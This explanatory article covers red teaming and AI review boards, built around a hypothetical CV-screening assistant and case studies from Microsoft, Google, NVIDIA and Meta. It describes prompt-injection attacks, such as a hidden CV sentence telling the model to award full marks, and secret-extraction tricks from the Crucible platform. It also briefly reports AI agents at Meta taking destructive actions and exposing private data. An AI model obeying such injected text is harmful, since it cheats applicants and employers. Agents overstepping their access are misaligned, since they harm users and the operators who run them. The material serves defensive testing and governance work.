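# Cross-functional review and red teaming of deployed AI systems for fairness and security

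## What a red team and a review board are

Red teaming is the practice of having people attack a plan, an organisation or a machine on its owner's behalf, to find its weaknesses before an enemy or an accident exposes them. Armies developed the practice, computer security specialists adopted it, and technology companies have applied it to artificial intelligence (AI) since about 2018. The red team reports how the system failed. Some organisations that use AI also keep a review board, a standing group from several professions that examines an AI system and advises or decides whether to use it, and on what terms.

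An AI system is the whole product in use. It includes the model, which is the trained program that produces text or a score, as well as the data, the surrounding software, the tools the model can operate, the interface and the people who run the system.

### Attackers, defenders and reviewers

*Red Team Blue Team Approach*, a glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines a red team as a group authorized to emulate a potential adversary's attack on an enterprise. The blue team defends the enterprise against these mock attackers, and a neutral white team referees. In AI work, the blue team also fixes the problems the red team finds. For example, *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) reports that Microsoft's AI red team only identifies risks, and the staff responsible for each product develop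 the remedies.

The Defense Science Board's *The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities* (2003), written by a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, uses the term more broadly, for any group that an enterprise sets up to challenge its own plans and assumptions. This includes devil's advocates and senior advisers who offer an independent view, as well as units that play the enemy in training. A devil's advocate need not attack anything. In 1998, for example, a committee chaired by Donald Rumsfeld read the same data on ballistic missiles as the intelligence agencies and came to different conclusions about the threat. AI red teams have widened the role in another way, by playing not only criminals but also ordinary users who run into trouble without meaning to.

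It is clearer to treat red teams and advisory boards separately, because attacking a system and answering for its use require different skills and authority. The Defense Science Board uses "red team" broadly enough to cover an advisory board, but its draft order for the Secretary of Defense includes the sentence "Red teams are not an oversight function."

Hadley, Blatecky and Comfort (2024), in *Investigating Algorithm Review Boards for Organizational Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance*, use "algorithm review board" to mean a committee that oversees how an organisation develops and uses algorithms, on technical and social grounds, including ethics. Of the 17 practitioners they interviewed in 2023, eight reported such a board, though none of the boards went by that name. Members included privacy officers, biostatisticians, clinicians and experts in law and security. Three of the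 eight boards had no power to make decisions.

The closest older institution is the institutional review board, the committee that protects human subjects in research. None of the interviewees thought it was sufficient for AI. It covers only research, and industry seldom needs one. For example, a company that buys software to sort job applications is not usually doing research, so no such board would review the purchase.

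### From war games to AI

In 1812 a Prussian nobleman, George Leopold von Reisswitz, presented his king with a table-top war game played on porcelain terrain. The army adopted the game only in 1824, after his son, a junior officer, had reworked it with accurate maps, dice and an umpire who hid from each side whatever it could not have seen. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) dates the army's adoption to 1812, apparently confusing the father's game with the son's. It also traces the colours to this game, with blue pieces for the Prussians and red for the enemy. An interview in The Parallax, *Why cybersecurity’s future may be in the hands of the devil’s advocate*, instead derives "red team" from the Soviet Red Army. The colours may well be older than the term. It seems well established that the US military was using the term by the 1960s for exercises that modelled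 Soviet behaviour, and *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) gives the same date. The RAND Corporation, a US research institute, ran simulations of this sort for the government during the Cold War.

War games also showed how such an exercise can go wrong. The Defense Science Board recounts that the Japanese navy spent four days in May 1942 gaming its plan to attack Midway. When the umpires ruled against the Japanese side, the presiding officer, Rear Admiral Ugaki, set their rulings aside. Someone asked what the carrier force would do if American carriers appeared on its flank, as they later did in the battle. The reply was vague, and nobody prepared a better one.

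By the early 1970s, teams of experts known as tiger teams had broken into several widely used operating systems. The US Air Force had already concluded that such teams could find weaknesses but could not prove that none were left, which is still true. In the 1980s, according to Majumdar and colleagues, the US National Security Agency set up red teams to assess classified systems. The attacks of September 11, 2001 renewed interest in red teaming, as government agencies looked for ways to question their own assumptions.

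*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) contains an early proposal to apply red teaming to AI. Microsoft founded its AI red team the same year, at first to look for conventional security flaws and inputs that fool a classifier. Red teaming drew wide public interest after ChatGPT was released in November 2022. According to *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024), the US government issued an order requiring AI developers to share the results of their red-team safety tests, but later rescinded it.

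The term "red teaming" has no settled meaning. Majumdar and colleagues complain that it has been narrowed to finding flaws in models. In April 2025 the international standards bodies ISO and IEC registered a project for a technical specification on red teaming AI systems, which is meant to include definitions.

### Benchmarks, penetration tests and audits

A benchmark scores models on a fixed set of test questions so that people can compare the models. A red team looks for ways a particular system could fail, and its members can change their approach as they learn. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) counts this freedom as red teaming's key advantage over benchmarks. Bullwinkel and colleagues add that a benchmark can only measure harms that somebody has already thought of. Red teaming takes much more human effort, but it can uncover a new kind of harm, for which somebody can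 then write a benchmark.

Neither method can easily show that a system is safe. If a system mishandles one input in a hundred, the chance that 1,000 independent tests all miss the fault is 0.99 to the power of 1,000, or about 1 in 23,000, so finding no failures is strong evidence against a fault that common. If the system mishandles one input in 100,000, the same 1,000 tests will find no failures about 99% of the time, so that result is almost no evidence that the fault is absent. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) derives a general rule that the harm rate at which finding no failures becomes informative is inversely proportional to the number of tests. None of the eight evaluation suites Kaur examined is nearly large enough to test for rare, catastrophic harms, though they are adequate for frequent ones.

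A similar limit applies to red teams, however inventive. Kaur judges a procedure by how much more often it would produce failures in an unsafe system than in a safe one, and a high rate of successful attacks does not measure that. In practice, a red team's findings can also depend on who is on it, what instructions it receives and how many rounds of attack it makes, among other factors listed in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

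Penetration testing is similar to red teaming, and people often confuse the two. A penetration tester looks for ways into a computer system and lists them. A red team starts with an adversary, works out what that adversary wants, and uses those goals to map the system's weaknesses. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* makes roughly the same distinction. In ordinary computer security, the defenders usually know a penetration test is coming, whereas a red team may arrive unannounced and try to deceive the staff as well as the software.

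An audit starts from a claim or a standard. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside scrutiny of the leading AI developers, defines an audit as a systematic process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims. The audit provides assurance that the organisation's statements are accurate or that it meets the standard. An auditor may well ask for a red team's report as evidence, and also ask what the organisation did in response.

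In practice, red teaming overlaps with other kinds of evaluation. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026) treats it as one form of AI auditing. Automation has also made it harder to distinguish from benchmarking, as *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) points out, because running thousands of stored attacks against a model is very like running a benchmark. A buyer who hears that a vendor red-teamed its product should therefore ask who did the testing, what they tested, and what they were looking for.

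### An example: the CV-screening assistant

A hypothetical employer receives more job applications than its recruiters can read. It buys access to a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text, and builds a CV-screening assistant around it. When an applicant uploads a CV to the employer's website, the assistant extracts the text and sends it to the model with the job description and the employer's scoring instructions. The model returns a score from 0 to 100 and a short summary. The assistant stores both and emails the recruiter a ranked list, and the recruiter decides whom to interview.

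Four parties have a hand in the result or a stake in it:

| Party | What they can see | What they can change |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | How it trained and tested the model; perhaps the requests that reach the model, depending on the contract | The model, its built-in safeguards, and the date on which a new version replaces the old |
| Employer | CVs, instructions, scores, emails and hiring results, but not the model's training data | The instructions, the software around the model, what the assistant may do, and whether to use it at all |
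| Recruiters | The ranked list and summaries, and the CVs if they open them | Whom they invite, and how much weight they give the score |
| Applicants | The upload page and, eventually, an answer | The wording and layout of their own CVs |

No party has all the information. The developer does not find out who got an interview, and the employer does not know what the model learned in training. Applicants have the least information, although a bad score harms them most. But applicants write the text that the model reads, which gives them a way to influence it that the recruiter may never notice.

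### Why the whole system needs testing

The employer needs to test the assistant even though the developer has probably tested the model before selling access to it, because the harm a model can do depends on what people use it for. Bullwinkel and colleagues compare one model in two jobs, as a creative writing assistant and as a summariser of patient records. A writer can keep or delete a detail the model invents in a short story, but a doctor may act on one it invents in a patient's record. If the CV-screening assistant invents a gap in someone's employment, that person could miss out on an interview, and neither the applicant nor the recruiter would necessarily find out.

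Another reason is how the parts fit together. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) observes that attackers take the easiest way in, whether the weakness is in the AI or in the ordinary software. Parts that are safe separately can also make an unsafe whole. A model that summarises text faithfully and a program that sends email are each harmless, but when they are combined, a stranger's web link can travel from a CV into a message that the recruiter trusts because it comes from the employer's own system. The paper also notes that, with proper controls, engineers can build a secure system from insecure parts.

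Microsoft's team found an example of this in a product that used AI to process video. The product relied on an outdated version of FFmpeg, common software for handling media files. An attacker might have been able to reach the company's internal resources by uploading a specially made video file. Questioning the model would not have revealed the flaw. The engineers updated the component and isolated it from the network.

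Tests of the model still matter. *Frontier AI Auditing* focuses on developers, not companies that only deploy other people's models, because an improvement to a model carries over to every product built on it. It also calls for separate assessments of how systems behave in particular high-risk settings, and it considers an audit of a company using a model fully credible only if somebody has also audited the model. The employer in the example would want evidence about the model from the developer and its own test of the finished assistant.

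### Fairness failures and security failures

A security failure is a breach of confidentiality, integrity or availability, the three traditional goals of computer security, which Sinha and colleagues find still apply to AI. The assistant would fail on confidentiality if it disclosed one applicant's CV to another. It would fail on integrity if a sentence hidden in a CV caused the model to give full marks, and on availability if too many uploads made it stop working.

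A fairness failure occurs when a system treats people worse because of a group they belong to, or for an irrelevant reason that mainly affects one group. For example, the assistant might score the same CV lower under a woman's name, or it might mark down applicants for career breaks that make no difference to the job, which would mainly affect mothers. These failures can happen in normal use, without an attack.

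For this reason, red teams also act as users who mean no harm. In one Microsoft exercise, testers gave an image generator prompts that mentioned people such as a secretary and a boss without specifying anyone's gender. They ran each prompt 50 times and labelled the genders in the pictures by hand. Bullwinkel and colleagues think harmful output is probably worse when an ordinary user gets it by accident than when an attacker has worked to extract it.

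The two kinds of failure also require different evidence. Testers can usually reproduce a security flaw, explain it and say how serious it is. They often do not know what caused a harmful output or how often it will recur, and people may disagree about whether it is harmful at all. One leaked CV is enough to prove a security failure, but testers have to compare many scores to find a pattern of unfairness, because a single low score may only mean that the applicant was unsuitable.

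Sinha and colleagues point out that traditional security red teams look mainly for damage to the organisation, such as lost money or reputation. A rejected applicant is outside the organisation, so a security team working to its usual brief could finish testing the assistant without comparing the scores of men and women.

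## How a cross-functional review board works

A review board raises questions that one profession working alone would leave out. An employment lawyer or a statistician on the board would probably ask how the CV-screening assistant scores men and women, even if the security team did not. Boards have no standard procedure and differ in how cases reach them, how closely they examine each case and whether they can refuse approval, but most go through similar steps.

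### From request to decision

Organisations differ in how systems reach the board. In the finance organisations and some of the health organisations that Hadley and colleagues studied, every algorithm goes to the board. Elsewhere, developers choose whether to ask for a review, or the board meets when a release is due. Several interviewees wanted the board involved from the planning stage.

A rule that covers only software built in-house would miss much of the CV-screening assistant, because the employer buys the model. Seven of the 17 interviewees named vendors and procurement as a difficulty. Vendors have no standard form for reporting on their AI, and it is unclear who is liable if that AI causes harm. The employer would do well to require a review before it signs the contract, before the assistant goes into use, and whenever the developer replaces the model.

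The product team then submits its documents. Four interviewees, all in finance or health, described boards whose members mostly read documents and technical reports on their own schedules, while a smaller group meets when necessary. One board used to require all developers to present their reports in person but stopped because scheduling was too difficult.

A useful file on the assistant would contain its scoring instructions, a list of what it can do (read CVs, store scores, send emails), the test results so far, and a description of how recruiters sort applications now. The board needs this description because it has to compare the assistant with the existing process, which may have its own faults.

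Next, someone sorts the cases by risk. Three interviewees said that riskier systems get a stricter review, and some boards use scores or thresholds to guide the decision. Approval times vary widely. At one finance organisation, low-risk approvals can be almost instant, while complicated ones take two weeks to a month. At one health organisation, a tool that works with electronic health records can take more than a year to approve, with several checkpoints of three to seven weeks each.

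Sorting systems by risk is easy to get wrong. The board could classify the assistant as low-risk office software that puts documents in order, or as a high-risk system that affects who gets a job. If the product team describes it as office software and nobody checks, it may get hardly any review.

The members then examine the case. Two interviewees described boards of 12 or more people that hand each review to a subcommittee of three or four. Some boards review a system several times during its development and send back comments or approve it with conditions. Finally, the board approves the system, rejects it, or gives advice that the product team may ignore.

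### Eight boards compared

The eight boards in the study differed at almost every step:

| Sector | Members | What the board reviews | When it meets | How it decides | Measure of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government | Privacy officers, researchers, industry and nonprofit representatives | Cases selected by risk | Quarterly | No decision power | Not specified |
| Technology | At least one sociotechnical and one technical member | Documentation | As releases require | No decision power | Not yet determined |
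| Health | One-third from leadership, such as a lead data scientist or director | Everything | As releases require | Majority vote | Approvals; issues caught before deployment |
| Health | Experts in ethics, privacy, security, law, operations and clinical care | Documentation | Monthly | Unanimous vote | Not yet determined |
| Health | At least a regulatory expert, a biostatistician and an operational leader | Everything | Monthly, with other work between meetings and around releases | Co-chairs decide | Tools registered; number and outcomes of reviews |
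| Health | Clinicians | What developers ask it to review | Members work separately | No decision power | Not specified |
| Finance | Model risk officers, with data scientists as needed | Everything, in proportion to risk | Members work separately | Consensus | Overdue findings |
| Finance | Model risk officers, with data scientists as needed | Everything, in proportion to risk | Members work separately | Consensus | No public failures |

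The voting rule affects how much influence each profession has. When the vote must be unanimous, a single security or ethics expert can hold up a release. Under majority voting, the other members can overrule that expert. On the board that uses majority voting, a third of the members come from leadership. When the co-chairs decide, the other members are in effect advisers.

Three boards had no power to stop what they reviewed. Interviewees considered holding people responsible a major challenge, especially where the board lacked this power. An advisory board may still have influence, but this depends on senior managers habitually following its advice.

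The same three boards also had no measure of success, and neither did the health board that votes unanimously. The other four used measures that were mostly easy to count but hard to interpret. The number of reviews shows how busy a board is. A lack of public failures could mean that the board stopped dangerous systems or that it never saw any. The number of issues caught before deployment is closer to measuring what a board is for, although a high count might also reflect careless developers. None of the interviewees could give a threshold for success.

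Five boards relied on volunteers, and three had members whose jobs included serving on the board. Two interviewees with volunteer boards had more volunteers than they needed, but another struggled to get timely work from people whose main job came first. Four organisations gave one official the power to approve algorithms, and three of those also had a board. Interviewees liked the speed and clear responsibility of this approach, but worried about the official's workload, narrow knowledge and possible conflicts of interest, and about what would happen when the official left.

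The study cannot show how common boards are, because Hadley and colleagues sought out people likely to take part in responsible-AI work, some of them at a conference on fairness in algorithms. They interviewed 17 of the 35 people they contacted. Most of those interviewed were technical staff, who may not have seen everything their organisation did. The findings also describe the summer of 2023, before the European Union had agreed on its AI Act.

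### Why finance and health were ahead

All four interviewees in health and both in finance had a review board. Only two of the other 11 did.

Banks had a head start in reviewing AI because they were already checking statistical models, such as those that estimate whether a borrower will repay. Many use "three lines of defence", in which the staff who build or use a model are responsible for its risks, a separate risk department challenges their work, and internal auditors check both. A bank could treat AI as one more kind of model. Health organisations also had established quality controls and were used to complying with regulation, though Hadley and colleagues believe they were the first to report how thorough algorithm review in health care had become.

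Ten of the 17 interviewees said AI governance works best when it builds on existing institutional bodies or methods, the factor named most often. Six named support from leadership. Money also mattered, but one interviewee from finance and one from health care said their organisations would not compromise on this work even when it was expensive, because patients, customers and reputation came first.

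The employer in the example may well have a data protection officer, a purchasing department and lawyers who check its hiring practices, even though it is probably not a bank or a hospital. Adding the assistant to their existing checks would be easier than setting up a new committee, provided someone has the authority to reject it.

### AI governance boards in US federal agencies

The US government made a board of this kind compulsory for its largest agencies. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025) gave them 90 days to convene an AI governance board or assign the work to an existing body. Vought directs the Office of Management and Budget, which sets management policy for federal agencies.

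The chair must hold the rank of deputy secretary or its equivalent, and the agency's chief AI officer is vice-chair. The board must include the offices responsible for information technology, cybersecurity, data, budget, statistics, law, privacy, civil rights and civil liberties. Depending on the matter, it also needs people from personnel, procurement, customer experience, programme evaluation and the office that will run the AI. It may consult outside experts. The board includes a wider range of professions than any of the eight above, and its chair is senior enough to settle disputes between departments.

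Vought has the board coordinate and govern the agency's use of AI, but the board does not necessarily approve or stop systems. Vought tells agencies to let trained officials "at the lowest appropriate level" assess and accept the risk of each use. The chief AI officer has to set up an independent review of the most consequential uses before an official accepts the risk.

Vought calls these uses "high-impact", meaning that the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on someone's rights or safety, whether or not a person oversees the decision. If an agency's recruiters used the CV-screening assistant and mostly interviewed the applicants it ranked highest, the assistant would probably qualify, even though a recruiter makes the final choice. Some categories of use count as high-impact by default, and a particular case can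 get a lighter review only if an official explains in writing why it is not high-impact.

Agencies must test high-impact AI before using it and complete an impact assessment, which covers the system's purpose, its expected benefit compared with the existing process, the quality of its data and its possible effects on privacy and civil rights. If an agency cannot see a vendor's code or training data, it must test by other means, such as querying the system and studying the answers. The employer in the example could do the same.

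A pilot is exempt from the requirements if it is small and short, the chief AI officer certifies it, people can opt out where possible, and the agency follows the usual practices where feasible. The chief AI officer can also waive a requirement that would increase risk overall or unacceptably impede critical work. The officer must report each waiver to Vought's office within 30 days and renew it every year, and the agency must publish a summary. An agency that neither complies nor has a waiver must stop using the AI.

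The memorandum replaced one from the previous administration and emphasizes adopting AI quickly more than its predecessor did. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, thought it kept the core governance requirements, but told MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, that it "remains to be seen" how faithfully agencies will carry them out.

### Automating review at Meta

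A board that meets monthly cannot examine thousands of cases. Meta reviews an average of 1,800 products, features and data practices a month, according to its *Privacy progress update*. It has tried to handle this volume by automating much of the work.

Until 2025, human reviewers did almost all of Meta's risk assessments and had to approve a new feature before it could reach billions of users. Citing internal documents, Allyn and Bond (2025) reported in *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy* that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of these assessments. Under the new process, a product team fills in a questionnaire and in most cases gets an "instant decision", which lists the risks and what the team must do about them. The team then verifies that it has met these requirements before launching the product. People review a project if it involves new risks or the team wants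 more feedback, but according to the documents, the team decides whether to request that review. Meta was also considering automated reviews in sensitive areas, including AI safety and risks to young people.

Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, objected that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts, and that Meta does not mainly judge them on privacy. Meta judges product teams on how quickly they launch products, among other things. He said some earlier self-assessments had become box-ticking exercises that missed significant risks. He did not oppose all automation, but he objected to pushing it too far. Katie Harbath, a former Facebook policy executive, told Allyn and Bond that a company that wants both speed and quality will need to use more AI, with people checking it.

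Meta replied that it was automating only low-risk decisions and auditing the results. Rob Sherman, its deputy chief privacy officer, went further in an interview reported by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, saying, "AI is not making risk decisions at Meta." He said people write the rules in advance and the system applies them. For example, people might write rules on deleting data, and the system would check each new product against them before a final human review. A person reviews anything the system flags or the rules do not cover.

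Whether this is a full answer depends on what the software does. Bloomberg Government's *AI Automation for Privacy Compliance Brings Set of Risks* distinguishes older tools, which follow rules people configured, from newer ones, which use a trained model to check for compliance. If software only applies a deletion rule, people have already made the decision. But somebody or something still has to decide which rules fit a new product and whether the product is unusual enough to need human review. If those decisions rest on the team's questionnaire, Krieger's objection still applies.

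This could go wrong with the CV-screening assistant. Suppose a questionnaire asks whether the product makes decisions about people. The team truthfully answers no, because the recruiter decides. The assistant then falls under the rules for low-risk office software, and nobody compares the scores of men and women. Everyone has followed the procedure, and the later audit will catch the mistake only if it happens to include this case and the auditor questions the answer.

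Writing for the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, Schroeder and Tobin-Miyaji (2025) make a broader case against automation in *Does Meta Care About User Safety?* They argue that a reviewer has to understand who will use a product, who will be affected and what the surrounding culture is like, which takes several disciplines. They think AI can only repeat patterns from past reviews, so it will miss new risks and copy the company's past willingness to accept harm. The claim about new risks is probably too strong for current models. The point about copying old standards is harder to dismiss, because Meta says it turns its experts' decisions on new cases into reusable requirements.

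But their evidence also counts against human review, even when several professions take part. They note that legal, policy and engineering staff at Meta, including its chief ethicist, had approved a document that allowed chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children.

### Job cuts and results at Meta

In October 2025 Meta cut more than 100 jobs in its risk organisation. The Week's *More than 100 risk team employees let go amid AI push*, drawing on the New York Times, says most of the affected staff reviewed projects for privacy and integrity risks, and mentions reports that executives were frustrated with the team for slowing products down. AI would review low-risk updates, and people would audit those reviews later and still review high or novel risks themselves. Michel Protti, the chief privacy officer for products, wrote in a staff memo that automation had made compliance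 "more accurate and reliable". Radical Compliance's *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams* quotes him as concluding that the company no longer needed as many roles in some areas.

By March 2026, the system was not only reading questionnaires but also filling in documents, scanning product proposals and looking for problems while engineers were still writing the code, according to *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review* (Protti, 2026). This should make reviews depend less on what the product team chooses to report. In most cases, Protti writes, AI does a first pass and experts check its accuracy. Meta also says that privacy is now a core part of how it evaluates engineering teams. This partly answers Krieger's objection, but it leaves out product managers and harms other than privacy.

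Protti claims "dramatically better outcomes" but gives no error rates. Even a small error rate would matter at this scale. If the system handled 90% of 1,800 monthly reviews and wrongly cleared one in a hundred, it would approve about 16 risky products or changes each month. To measure the rate, Meta could have experts review a random sample of cases without seeing the system's decisions, then publish how often the experts disagreed with the system and how serious the missed risks were. Meta would need the same figures for human reviewers to know whether automation had improved the reviews or made them worse.

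Meta has released such a comparison for content moderation, the separate job of removing posts that break its rules. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports the company's claim that its newer AI systems make 13% fewer mistakes than people when acting on violating posts and find 10% more violations. Employees told the Guardian that the change had been a mess and that the systems struggle with nuance, particularly in languages other than English.

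Other signs of trouble at Meta are hard to connect to risk review. InternetUA's *Цукерберг хотів скоротити 60% працівників Meta і замінити їх ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Reuters investigation, reports a 40% rise in major technical incidents and possible data leaks. It also mentions destructive actions by AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own. Meta was changing many other things at the time. Reuters's *Mark Zuckerberg had a bold plan to replace Meta staff with AI* (2026) reports that the company laid off 10% of its workforce in May 2026, hours after calling off planning for another round in November.

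In November 2026, Meta employees raised concerns about Muse, the company's new AI agent. *This seems like an extreme privacy violation* (Ma, 2026) describes a reminder Muse sent to an employee's personal phone, telling her to answer her sister's message on Signal, an encrypted messaging service. Reuters' *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (2026) reports that staff feared the agent was mixing up conversations from different accounts and exposing private data. A privacy review ought to look for this kind of failure, but the incident does not show whether software or people missed it, or whether a reviewer had warned about it and been overruled.

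Outside authorities have some influence over Meta's reviews. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, has supervised the company since 2012, and in 2019 Meta agreed to pay $5 billion in a further privacy settlement. Meta was still disputing the FTC's power to enforce that settlement in November 2026, when its lawyer told a federal judge that only the court had jurisdiction over it, according to Law360's *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement*.

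## How an internal AI red team is organised and runs a test

A red team tests the system itself, while a review board mostly reads what other people have written about it. The red team therefore needs a working copy of the system, permission to break it, and people who know how. Companies disagree about where in the organisation those people should work and whether the same team should look for both security weaknesses and unfair treatment. Most of the evidence comes from companies' accounts of their own teams, which rarely mention failures.

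### Where the testers sit

A central team tests products from across the company. Its members can take a technique that worked on one product and try it on the next, and they do not report to the manager whose launch they might delay. But products have to wait to be tested, and the testers start out knowing little about each one. For example, a central tester would have to learn how recruiters use the CV-screening assistant's ranked list, which the product team already knows.

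Testers inside the product team have that knowledge and can test continuously. According to Google's *Responsibility & Safety*, the company's internal Gemini team constantly attacks its own model with automated tools. Google says this has made the model significantly better at resisting indirect prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in a document or web page make a model act against its operator's wishes. Some of these testers do red teaming alongside their usual work, as did engineers among the 17 people interviewed in China for *Organization Matters* (2025).

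The drawback is that these testers share a manager and a deadline with the people who built the product. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* warns that internal teams of any kind may never recommend blocking a release, because they have a conflict of interest. The six exercises it examined, mostly run by AI companies, all found problematic behaviour, but none led the developer to withhold the model. The developers may have fixed enough to justify release, but they published too little for outsiders to tell.

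Google also has separate teams for different kinds of failure. Its AI Red Team imitates hostile states, criminals and malicious insiders, while Trust and Safety staff test for abusive content, according to Fabian and Rosenblatt's *How Google Does It* (2026). Google's *Responsible AI Progress Report* (2025) also separates security from content. The company's Content Adversarial Red Team completed more than 350 exercises in 2025, according to The AI Track's *Google Publishes 2026 Responsible AI Progress Report*.

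Google has had specialists in fairness as well. In an undated article, Google interviewed three women who worked on "ProFair", its programme for testing whether products treat people fairly. Before a launch, they looked for ways an application, model or dataset might work worse for some users because of unfair bias. They also taught product teams to run such tests. One analyst had studied the Middle East and Spanish, and said this helped her understand how products affect people from different cultures. The article does not cover how many problems the team found or whether anyone fixed them. Google's *Trust and Safety Analyst, Product Fairness, Responsible AI*, a job advertisement that circulated later, places similar work in Trust and Safety.

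Separate fairness and security red teams can each hire for their own subject, and urgent security work is less likely to crowd out fairness testing. But a product team may have to go through two sets of tests, and each red team may assume that the other is handling a problem that concerns both.

NVIDIA's red team combines data scientists with offensive security staff, whose job is to attack computer systems, and belongs to the information security department. It divides an assessment into reconnaissance, technical vulnerabilities, model vulnerabilities, and harm and abuse, which includes bias. NVIDIA acknowledges that existing security, research and responsible-AI teams could each handle part of an assessment, but it found that people learned more and worked better on the same team or neighbouring ones. Its security staff have contributed to academic papers, and its data scientists have been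 credited with finding software flaws.

A combined team can still take on its department's priorities. NVIDIA lists three main risks: technical compromise, damage to its reputation, and failure to comply with rules. All three are losses to the company, so harm to a rejected applicant would count only if the case reached the press or a regulator. NVIDIA also encourages its technical staff to consider harm and abuse, but an employer copying this team to test the CV-screening assistant should add someone who understands discrimination in hiring.

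### Microsoft's team and its threat model

Microsoft's central team also covers both subjects. It started with security in 2018 and later took on responsible-AI harms, such as gender stereotypes in generated images and bad responses to users in distress. Microsoft says the team had completed more than 80 operations covering more than 100 products by October 2024, and calls it one of the first red teams in the industry to cover both areas. These figures show that a single team can work on a large scale, but they don't show how many faults it found or missed.

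Testing such different products requires a common way to describe what went wrong. Bullwinkel and colleagues use a threat model, a written account of who might cause harm, by what route, through which weakness and with what effect. It has five parts, shown here for two possible failures of the CV-screening assistant:

| Part | What it records | A deliberate attack | An ordinary use |
|---|---|---|---|
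| System | The product under test | The assistant, including its email and stored scores | The same |
| Actor | The person the red team imitates | An applicant who wants an interview at any cost | A parent returning to work |
| Tactics and techniques | What the actor does | Hides a sentence in the CV telling the model to give full marks | Uploads an accurate CV |
| Weakness | What makes the failure possible | The model confuses text in the CV with the employer's instructions | The scoring instructions reward unbroken employment |
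| Impact | The resulting harm | A better applicant loses an interview | The parent loses an interview |

Because the actor can be an ordinary user, one format can serve for both security and fairness.

The team fills in the table roughly from the bottom up. Bullwinkel and colleagues advise starting with what the system can do and what harm it could lead to where people use it, then working back to the ways someone might cause that harm. A team that starts with "a qualified applicant is never interviewed" will soon think of hidden text and career breaks. It might also think of a two-column CV that the software extracts in the wrong order, which no list of attacks on AI would include. A team that starts with a list of known attacks might spend days getting the assistant to write an obscene poem that no recruiter would see. Because a team can only work back from harms it has imagined, it should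 also leave some time for testing without a plan.

Leaving repairs to the product team, as Microsoft's red team does, makes sense because the product team knows the code and will have to maintain any changes. If the red team designed the repair, it would later be testing its own work. The drawback is that the red team depends on others to act on its findings. Microsoft recommends "break-fix cycles", repeated rounds of attack, measurement and repair, which make a system harder to attack but not perfectly safe.

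### One operation, from scoping to report

Google's AI Red Team starts an exercise by deciding who the attacker is, what they can do and what they want. For the CV-screening assistant, the employer's red team might choose an applicant with no technical training who has read online advice about hiding text in a CV. The applicant's goal would be to move from the bottom half of the ranking into the top ten. The team should settle this before testing, so that nobody can later redefine success to suit the results. For high-risk systems, *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of research on AI agents, recommends also recording whether the attacker is an insider, which tools they can access and how far the testers may deceive staff.

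The next step is to set the rules of engagement, which define what the testers may and may not do. Fabian and Rosenblatt report that Google's team can attack only systems that its parent company, Alphabet, fully owns and manages. Testers cannot bribe, coerce or threaten anyone, and they never touch real customer data, creating artificial accounts to attack instead. The employer could invent a vacancy and a set of applicants, and send the assistant's emails to a test mailbox, so that no real applicant loses an interview because of the exercise. It would also need to check its contract with the model's developer, because it does not own the model.

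Google's testers keep a detailed log of everything they do. The log protects them if anyone questions their conduct, and it helps the blue team tell the exercise from a real attack. Afterwards, the two teams compare the log with what the blue team detected.

To test the assistant, the red team would first upload an ordinary CV several times to see how much its score varies. It would then add the hidden sentence, upload the CV again and try different wording. Fabian and Rosenblatt say that attacking AI is closer to manipulating a person than to exploiting a conventional software flaw, because the same attempt can work once and fail the next time. The team therefore needs to repeat each attack and calculate its attack success rate, the share of attempts that reach the goal. Even if that rate were only one in 50, the trick would have about a 55% chance of working at least once if 40 applicants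 each tried it once.

Some attacks require access that an applicant does not have. At Google, the conventional red team may break into an internal system first so that the AI specialists can continue the attack from there. The employer's security staff could similarly test whether an intruder can reach the file that holds the scoring instructions.

Google's team writes up its results as "attack narratives" and shares them with the staff concerned. A report on the assistant should include the CVs, the model version, the number of attempts, what the recruiter saw and whether the blue team noticed. It should also list any important risks the team chose not to test, as *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* recommends. Otherwise a manager might think the team had looked for unfair scoring and found none, when it had tested only for hidden text.

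### What people and automated tools each do

Repetitive tests, such as uploading the same CV 50 times, are tedious to do by hand. Microsoft's team built PyRIT, a free toolkit that can generate prompts, run attacks and score the responses. Microsoft still wants people to judge answers in specialist fields, recognise what counts as harmful in different cultures, and assess how a chatbot treats someone in distress. It gave these reasons in early 2025, and the need for people to judge specialist answers has probably weakened as models have improved.

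The largest comparison of manual and automated attacks seems to favour automation. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users of Crucible, a website where people try to make protected language models reveal secrets or break other rules. Users who automated at least some of their attempts at a challenge solved it 69.5% of the time, compared with 47.6% for those who worked only by hand and 76.9% for those who relied entirely on automation.

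Two examples show how automated and manual testing differ. One automated session failed 613 times before extracting a secret from a database by misspelling the name of a forbidden table. Someone working by hand succeeded on the twelfth attempt by asking the model for the answer to a riddle.

The gap probably overstates the benefit of automation. Users chose their own method, and those who can write an attack program may be better attackers anyway. The researchers also had to guess who had used automation, partly from the number of requests. They initially labelled any session with ten or fewer requests as manual, so many people who quickly gave up would have counted as manual failures. The researchers work for Dreadnode, which runs Crucible and develops tools for automated red teaming.

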